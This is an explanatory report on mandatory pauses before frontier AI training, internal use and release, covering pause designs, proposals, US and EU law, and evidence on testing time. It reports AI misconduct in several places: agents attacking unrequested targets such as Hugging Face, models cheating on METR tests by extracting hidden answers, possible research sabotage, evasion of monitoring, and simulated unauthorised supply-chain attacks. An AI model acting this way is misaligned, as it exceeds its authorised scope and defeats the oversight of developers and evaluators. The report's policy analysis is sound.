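# Mandatory pauses before frontier AI training runs and releases

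## What is a time-limited pause, and where could it fall?

A time-limited pause is a period during which the developer of a frontier AI model must wait before training the model, using it to build its successor, or releasing it to customers. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models and largely set their own timetables.

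Calls for a pause date back at least to a 2023 open letter. They gained weight in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that models had begun to speed up the building of the next models, which is known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face.

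### How a developer makes a frontier model

In January, the developer of Heron, an invented model, decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and which tests it will have to pass. The decision is expensive from the start because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the data, labour and computing power for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

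Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, runs from 1 February to 30 April. Heron processes an enormous body of text and images while the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. For real models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can still stop the run or delete the result, losing money and time, but it cannot undo a theft. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights has the model, even if the developer deletes the original. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, rates American companies as far from secure against a hostile state. An irreversible theft is therefore possible as soon as the weights are worth stealing, perhaps months before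 the public hears of the model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, from 1 May to 15 June. Heron attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for succeeding. Some tasks involve operating computers, so Heron is already taking actions, inside a sealed test environment or "sandbox", well before it is a product. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems were under evaluation at the time.

Testing overlaps with training, and developers usually alternate between RL and tests until the results satisfy them. Heron's last round of tests, from 16 June to 10 July, checks for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, and adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

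Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, starts on 16 June. Heron writes code, runs experiments and helps to design its own successor. Outsiders know little about this stage at any company. The developer can switch Heron off in a minute, but undoing its contributions is harder. The AI Futures Project worries that a capable enough model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve its own aims. If Heron did either unnoticed, switching it off would leave the damage in its successor.

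The developer releases Heron on 15 July. If it runs Heron only on its own servers, it can later withdraw the model, but by then rivals may have trained smaller models on Heron's answers, a cheap technique called distillation. If the developer publishes the weights, it can never recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

A pause could fall before any of these steps, and its position matters because each step has effects that cannot be undone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that where nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if somebody can prevent it. Release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, the paper adds, and many of the earlier ones look minor, such as which tests to run or which incidents to treat as small. A pause just before release cannot prevent a theft that happens earlier. The paper's list of actions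 that an outside supervisor should be able to stop includes training runs above a stated size and the operation of agents outside a sandbox, as well as release. Amodei has moved in the same direction. The law he proposed in November 2026 would require risk assessments when a company begins to train a frontier model or to use it internally, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news summary from Diario TI.

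Heron's calendar simplifies the order of the stages. In practice, stages overlap, and developers continue fine-tuning a model after release. A rule that counts days from "the end of training" therefore needs a definition of that date.

### Six features of a pause

Two policies called "pauses" can have little else in common. Comparing them requires knowing what triggers each pause, which work stops and which is exempt, how long the pause lasts, what ends it, and whom it binds.

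A pause may start at a scheduled step, such as the end of training, or in response to a finding. In *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett propose pausing each time a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose pausing when there is a backlog of checks. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, and would state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. A widening gap between the two times would only be a warning sign, but work would have to wait if the required checks were incomplete.

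Pauses vary widely in what work they stop. The AI Futures Project's bluntest option, which it presents as a stopgap, would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. A narrower option would let training continue but allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier. Under that rule, Heron, which finished training on 15 June, could not be used to develop its successor until the following March.

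Most proposals exempt safety work, but the exemption is hard to write because much research improves both a model's safety and its capability. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate the two. For a related rule, it suggests making companies publish their safety work, so that any company that included capability research would be sharing it with competitors. A company that enforces its own pause also decides for itself what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic in a hostile blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*.

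A pause's length and the way it ends are separate features. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January and kept the option of a longer delay if its safety and security work had not gone well enough. The delay until January is therefore the minimum length, and after that the pause ends when Anthropic judges that the work has gone well enough.

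Last, a pause may bind one company, every frontier developer in a country, or developers everywhere. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, under Alaga and Schuett's scheme other developers are notified when one company's model fails, and they also pause work on similar models.

### Five kinds of rule on one calendar

Pauses can be classified by how they end. A **fixed-end pause** ends on a date set in advance, regardless of what anyone finds during it. A **condition-based pause** ends only when the developer meets stated requirements. A **waiting period** is a minimum time between one step and the next. A **review clock** gives the reviewer a maximum number of days, after which the developer may proceed. An **indefinite moratorium** has no end date and no stated requirements for lifting it. The following examples apply these to Heron, with lengths chosen only for illustration.

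| Rule | How it applies to Heron | Heron starts work on its successor | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The developer follows its own plan | 16 June | 15 July |
| Fixed-end pause | Release stops for 30 days from 15 July | 16 June | 14 August, whatever the tests show |
| Condition-based pause | Heron fails a cyberattack test on 5 July and must pass it before release | 16 June | 25 July if repair and retest take 20 days; no date if nobody finds a repair |
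| Waiting period | 45 days must pass after training before Heron does AI research | 30 July | 15 July |
| Review clock | A reviewer has up to 45 days from 15 June to examine the release | 16 June | 15 July if the reviewer clears it by then; 30 July if the reviewer stays silent |
| Indefinite moratorium | A ban on pretraining begins on 1 January | Never, unless somebody lifts the ban | Never, unless somebody lifts the ban |

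The waiting period and the review clock are both 45 days long, but the waiting period is a minimum and the review clock is a maximum. Nobody can end the waiting period early, which protects people who want more time. The review clock protects the developer from a slow reviewer and adds no delay if the reviewer is quick, so a law with a 45-day review clock may not contain a pause at all.

A waiting period may also add no delay. Heron's release already comes 30 days after its training ends, so a 30-day minimum between those two steps would not postpone it, whereas a 30-day fixed-end pause that begins on the planned release date always adds 30 days. In the waiting-period row, the public gets Heron about two weeks before Heron is allowed to do AI research. The AI Futures Project considers this reversal of the usual order a benefit of its nine-month rule, because society gets access to a new model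 before the model starts speeding up the development of its successors.

A condition-based pause can be hard to distinguish from a moratorium from the outside. If no one knows how to meet the condition, the developer is stuck as it would be under a moratorium, except that it knows what would end the pause. A waiting period that an agency may extend mixes two types, since it starts with a fixed end but can become condition-based.

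These distinctions also explain how Anthropic can reject a general halt and still accept a short gap between two steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announces a 14-day waiting period at his own company. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the danger calls for a general halt. He compares the laboratories to a driver in thick fog near a precipice, who needs to stop the car and would gain almost nothing by slowing down slightly. The two men disagree about whether development should continue at all, and choosing between a 14-day and a 60-day pause does not settle that.

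### Four ways a pause might help

Amodei recalls that people responded to the 2023 pause proposals by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" There are at least four answers, and advocates often don't distinguish between them.

One benefit of a pause is that staff can recover. People who have worked long hours through a training run can sleep, take days off and return to the same model and evidence with clearer heads. This requires them to stop working. If the same engineers spend their nights hunting for security flaws, the pause may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they won't get any rest. Recovery time depends on the people and how tired they are, and a more capable model does not by itself lengthen it.

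New evidence may also arrive during a pause, as slow tests finish and analysts fully review logs they had only skimmed. In the OpenAI case, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount it, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. One incident does not support a general rule, and they do not draw one, but it is an example of a warning that took weeks of further work to interpret. The length of a pause for this purpose depends on the slowest test or analysis that could change the decision. Some evidence will not arrive however long the pause lasts, because it appears only once people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of this problem for governments as the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be misguided and waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

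A pause can give employees time to object and outside evaluators time to review. An employee who thinks the decision is wrong has to read the results, write down the objection and get an answer from someone who can change it. An outside evaluator has to do the same with less background knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come before the decision, from a person whose pay and promotion do not depend on the project going ahead. They warn that if the company logs objections afterwards, the record can show only that somebody listened. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most telling measure. How long the pause needs to be depends on how many people must read and reply. Time alone will not be enough if reviewers lack access to the model or if people who object lose their careers.

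Finally, engineers can fix problems by closing a security hole, retraining the model or building better monitoring. How long this takes depends on the fault, and some faults have no known fix. A patch may take an afternoon, while Amodei discusses what an extra year or two could achieve in alignment, the work of making models reliably do what their developers intend.

One pause length is unlikely to suit all four needs. A long weekend might rest a team but leave a six-week test unfinished. Reviewers can challenge evidence only once it exists, so their time must be added to the time for testing. The engineers who most need rest are often the ones who know how to make the repairs, so rest and repairs may also have to happen at different times.

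## What pauses have been proposed, and what does the law require?

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly.

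Most other work could continue. The signatories hoped that researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. They also expected laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

The proposed pause would last at least six months, which leaves open what would happen afterward. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which sounds like a condition for restarting. They did not say who would judge whether developers had met it, and the public debate mostly treated the proposal as a six-month pause.

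No leading laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A binding rule on the letter's terms might have interrupted Google's main project and had little effect on OpenAI, which was ahead.

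### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period that would restrict one use of a new model, but not its training or release. It is one of five elements that Amodei wants in American AI law. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as an employee), and a power to block models that are too capable for their safeguards.

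Amodei proposes a waiting period before a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help make future frontier models more capable. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would give a qualified agency discretion to extend the period substantially. The forecaster Lifland (2026) reproduces the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

Amodei observes that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data, which he regards as unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, and the successor would do the same, without any person taking part in the work or understanding it. Amodei thinks that models cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let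 them. He proposes using time to set a limit between these extremes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison with a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

Heron, the invented model from the previous section, finished training on 15 June. Its developer could not use it to work on its successor until 14 August under a 60-day wait, or until 13 September under a 90-day wait. The developer could still release Heron on 15 July, and could begin pretraining the successor at any time if its researchers used only older models or none. Employees could use Heron for legal work or customer support during the wait.

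The passage that Lifland reproduces leaves unclear whether the agency could only change the length of the wait for everybody in advance, say from 90 days to 180, or could also lengthen a wait already under way because a test had gone badly. In that case, the end of the wait would depend on a condition rather than being fixed. The passage mentions no power to shorten the wait.

According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei expects narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety, and the agency he has in mind is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The law would bind only American laboratories.

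Nobody has settled the definitions that determine which American laboratories the waiting period would bind. Hot Air's article includes a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic counts any model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations as a frontier model, although the leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. If that is accurate, the label would cover many models well behind the leaders. The waiting period also applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities, but the basis for comparison is unspecified. Companies that are catching up would escape the wait if their models are compared with the best in the world, but would face it with every large improvement if each model is compared with the company's own previous one.

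### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, which Amodei describes as an experiment. According to the commitment, which Häggström quotes, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The rule covers only research with that aim, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety or security work from the first day. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

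The voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei recommends for the law, and no agency could extend it. A waiting period lets the public see a new model before it is used to build its successor only if the wait is longer than the gap between the end of training and release. For Heron, a 14-day wait would end on 29 June, more than two weeks before public release, so Heron would already be in use to build its successor before outsiders saw it. A 60-day wait would end a month after release.

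Forecasters have estimated how much either version would slow AI development. Lifland's median estimate is that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

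The delay can be longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. Gould and Bostock explain that it stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They point out that Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He acknowledges that these assumptions are generous and stresses that the ranges around his medians are wide. The estimates are mainly useful for comparing waits of different lengths.

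### A stopgap and a nine-month rule

Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, had earlier published two proposals that involve a pause. It called them tentative and said it had worked them out in about a week.

The first is the stopgap that reserves all computing power for customers. It covers models that companies use only internally, and any chips that customers did not need would sit idle. It would also halt safety research that needs those chips. The group would like to allow this research but expects that doing so would complicate a rule that appeals mainly because a government could impose it quickly. The pause has no set end date. It would last until the government had introduced other measures under which training could resume, and companies could not control how quickly officials did that. The group would skip this step if models with catastrophic capabilities still seemed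 far enough away.

The second proposal would let AI research use only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier. This is a waiting period like Amodei's, but much longer than his 60 to 90 days or Anthropic's 14. It is also broader, because it covers any AI system that assists with AI research, even if it is only a small advance over the last one. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy for companies to exploit. An alternative version would replace the nine-month wait with a limit on capability, measured by a general index of model performance.

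A rule of this form has more effect as models take over more of the research. While they contribute little, a laboratory loses little by using an old one. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since the delay would be greatest if progress became very fast. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development also have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to have little effect.

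The group recommends choosing between the nine-month rule and a limit on how companies use their computing power. Under the limit, companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The limit would slow development without pausing it.

### A wait before any internal use

Amodei's proposal would let a company use a new model internally from the first day for everything except capability research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposes a law setting a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which the developer could only test the model's safety and continue training it.

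The proposal also fixes the starting date, which the others leave open. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Under annawang's rule, the clock starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. If the weights change, the hash no longer matches, so the developer cannot file an early checkpoint and then quietly use a later one. The developer can file several checkpoints during training and test each as it goes, so the wait can begin before everything else has finished.

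The rule covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. It does not apply below a minimum level of capability. A developer that wrongly claims its model falls outside the rule would face a penalty, though annawang has not decided what it should be.

One exception is for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor may authorise only that checkpoint, and only for that purpose. The body that sets the standards then confirms or revokes the permission.

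Annawang considered making the developer stop training the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also accumulate during the delay, so progress might jump once training resumed.

The wait would grow because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Annawang mentions problems that arise when many agents work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model remembers earlier work. A 10-day test cannot show what an agent does in its third week. Annawang presents 10 days as a starting point and gives no evidence that it is enough for today's models.

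### Proposals that end on a condition

Other proposals and policies set a requirement but no fixed length of time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's own practice. Its models move from research to internal deployment and then to release, and each move requires a safety review. The company may refer decisions to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

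The last of Amodei's five elements is similar but puts a government agency in charge. The agency would specify which safety and security measures a model needs at each level of capability, and would block the training or use of any model that lacked them. Amodei's programme combines a wait that applies even when the tests look good with a block that lasts until the developer meets the requirements, and satisfying one would not exempt a company from the other.

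Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would set a maximum. The group gives a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month as an example, and concedes that this is enormously high by aviation standards. It also doubts that a government could run such a system well without considerable preparation.

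Lifland wants to go further than any of these and stop AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. The pause would therefore last until the talks succeeded or failed, and nobody can predict when that would be.

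The most restrictive proposal is a ban. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Its supporters want certain systems never to exist, which sets it apart from the other proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What stops | What is exempt | Length | What ends it | Whom it binds |
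|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Nothing; starts at once | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Work on existing systems | At least 6 months | Unclear after the minimum | All AI laboratories |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | The new model's use in capability research | Probably some safety and security work | 60 to 90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it | US frontier developers |
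| Anthropic's own rule | End of training | The new model's use in capability research | Safety and security research | 14 days | The date | Anthropic |
| AI Futures Project, stopgap | Government order | All improvement of frontier models | Service to customers | Open | Other rules are ready | US frontier developers |
| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | End of training | The new model's use in any AI research | Possibly testing, safety research and monitoring | About 9 months | The date | US frontier developers |
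| annawang | Developer files a hash | Nearly all internal use | Safety testing, further training, emergencies | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | The date | Developers of covered models |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Each new stage | The move to that stage | Work within the current stage | Open | A successful review | OpenAI |

The 2023 signatories wanted time to write safety rules, Annawang wants slow tests to finish, and Amodei wants risk prevention to catch up with capabilities. None of these authors argues for a pause to give laboratory staff rest or time to reflect. Even the more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies who signed an open letter on pacing asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to the AI Futures Project.

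A pause meant to let tired people recover would therefore be a new proposal and would need a different rule. During a wait like Amodei's, every engineer at the company could still work late on the next model, as long as the newest one did not help. The wait could even add to their workload if they had to do by hand what the new model would have done for them. The 2023 letter would have stopped a whole category of training, but its signatories wanted the same researchers to do other work.

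### What American law requires

President Trump created a voluntary federal testing scheme in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. Companies can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

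Companies may decline to take part in the order's thirty-day scheme, and those that take part may release their models even if the testers find a problem or have not finished. The order therefore sets neither a minimum wait nor a binding review period. At least at first, outsiders could not easily judge how the scheme works in detail. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

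The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary too. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it cannot require a company to wait.

California has gone further and made some duties compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or upon release, so the law requires no wait between the two.

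The time limits in SB 53 are deadlines for reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give officials some information about a stage the public rarely sees, but the developer can keep using the model while officials review them.

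The main duties under New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no time limit on the prohibition. The final version follows California's approach more closely and relies on published safety plans and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. It sets no minimum wait and no fixed period for review.

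States might later add their own waiting periods if Congress lets them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If federal law instead overrode state rules, states could not require a longer wait than Congress did.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates frontier models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

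The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since a developer plans the size of a run in advance, it may have to send the notice before training begins. The Act does not require the developer to wait for a reply before training or for approval before release.

The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, a power that the American order does not provide. This could produce a condition-based pause in sales, but only after officials had identified a problem.

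Heron's developer could comply with all of these laws without changing its schedule. It would notify the Commission around the start of pretraining on 1 February, begin using Heron to develop its successor on 16 June, and publish its safety report when it releases the model on 15 July.

| Measure | Minimum wait | Review clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None that binds; voluntary testing for up to 30 days before release | Issued in June 2026 |
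| California's SB 53 | None | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for frontier models | None | None | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days before use in capability research | None | An outline for legislation |

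## How much time do training and release decisions get now?

No law sets a minimum wait, so each company decides how long to test a model before using or releasing it. Evidence on how long companies take is patchy and comes mostly from journalists and outside evaluators.

### Testing before release

The best-documented case of rushed testing came in spring 2024, before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The company had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, internal rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply them. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished, testers fitted the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

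A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. These preparations make the single week less alarming, but they did not help OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the findings and advises the company's leaders. The team warned the group that it would have little time for analysis. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

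In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's account of the story, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Its sources also said that testing had become less thorough. Part of the reduction in time may be harmless, since a team that has built a test for one model can rerun it quickly on the next. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

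In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. They say that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, and give the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the evaluation company Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had for less than a week.

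METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May, on both GPT-5 and another product, and met the company roughly every week. It also describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI reportedly fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A quick fix protects users only if someone has first had time to find the flaw. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access helps because evaluators can design tests for the particular model, then debug and rerun them.

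The length of testing is harder to establish for models released in 2026. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions and information METR received, but not how many days it had. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

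More time might have allowed METR to write tests that were harder to cheat on. METR also warns that a future model might misbehave less visibly because it has learned to evade the company's monitoring, and more time would not have solved that problem. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, and that traditional testing before release does not provide it.

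OpenAI describes the testing of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". In its safety report on the preview version, the company says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. A GPU hour is one chip running for an hour, so the search could have taken about three days on 10,000 chips or about a month on 1,000. The figure therefore does not show how long anyone had to study the results.

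OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's next flagship model, describes a new step before internal deployment. Astra had to go through alignment tests that could block its use, then an initial period of restricted use inside the company. The card's account of this period does not give its length.

Evidence about Astra continued to change after its release began on 3 September. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove Astra was reliable in all settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported publicly that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute may have told OpenAI earlier.

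| Model | Who tested it | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | Six months, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI | One week for the preparedness tests |
| OpenAI's newer models in early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| GPT-5 (2025), biological safeguards | UK AISI | Up to about three months |
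| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not stated |

These figures mix whole testing programmes with the access one outside group had, so they do not form a trend. Important tests had to fit into a week or less in both 2024 and 2025, but the figures do not show whether testing time shrank or grew in 2026.

### How often new models arrive

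The pace of releases helps explain why testing windows are short. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to a timeline in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose engineers used these models. OpenAI began releasing Astra 69 days after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluation as long as METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would take about 40% of that interval.

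A company can test one model while it trains the next, so frequent releases do not require short tests. But the same few specialists may have to examine both models. If questions about the first take longer to answer than expected, the specialists must either leave them unanswered or start late on the second.

The leading models are also close in ability. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of performance. With a gap that small, a few weeks' delay could determine which company sells the best model. This gives companies a motive to hurry, though it does not prove that competition shortened any particular test. The GPT-4o case is more direct evidence of time pressure, because OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and the testers had to work towards it.

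### How long people work

Nathan Lambert, who trains the Olmo language models, writes first-hand about overwork in Interconnects' *Burning out*. People in the industry talk about "996", which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Lambert thinks plenty of this talk is showing off on social media, but that enough of it is real to affect him and his friends. He also cites a Wall Street Journal article about AI workers who work 100-hour weeks. Top researchers told the newspaper they worked these hours by choice.

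Lambert attributes the hours partly to competition and partly to the growing complexity of the work. When ChatGPT launched, training after pretraining had two or three stages, and one or two people could manage some of the processes. Teams now have to coordinate many versions of a model and merge parts of them into the final product. Each person has to keep more technical detail in mind, and there is always another experiment to run or a colleague's code to check. Lambert says that as he becomes more burnt out, his writing gets worse and he is less able to spot technical dead ends.

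This last observation matters for release decisions, which also depend on someone noticing that a plan has gone wrong. But it is one person's judgement of his own work, and Olmo does not come from a frontier company. The Wall Street Journal's interviews cover the right industry, but reporters look for striking cases. Establishing typical hours would require a survey that separates the weeks before a release from the rest of the year. It would also need to separate engineers from the executives who approve the release, who may be well rested even when the test team is exhausted.

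### Who reviews the code when AI writes it?

Time can also run short because there is more to check. The company studied by He and colleagues makes business software and is not an AI laboratory, but it has unusually detailed records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

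The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times what it was before, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

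The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, so this does not prove that people stopped paying attention. But it is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and the extra work exceeded it.

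Longer hours accounted for little of the extra work. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

The company's simplest measures of quality did not get worse. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers say only that they found no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss undetected defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. Much of the lost human review may have been unnecessary, but these results don't establish that. A laboratory also has more to lose from a single missed fault, for example in the code that keeps an agent inside its sandbox.

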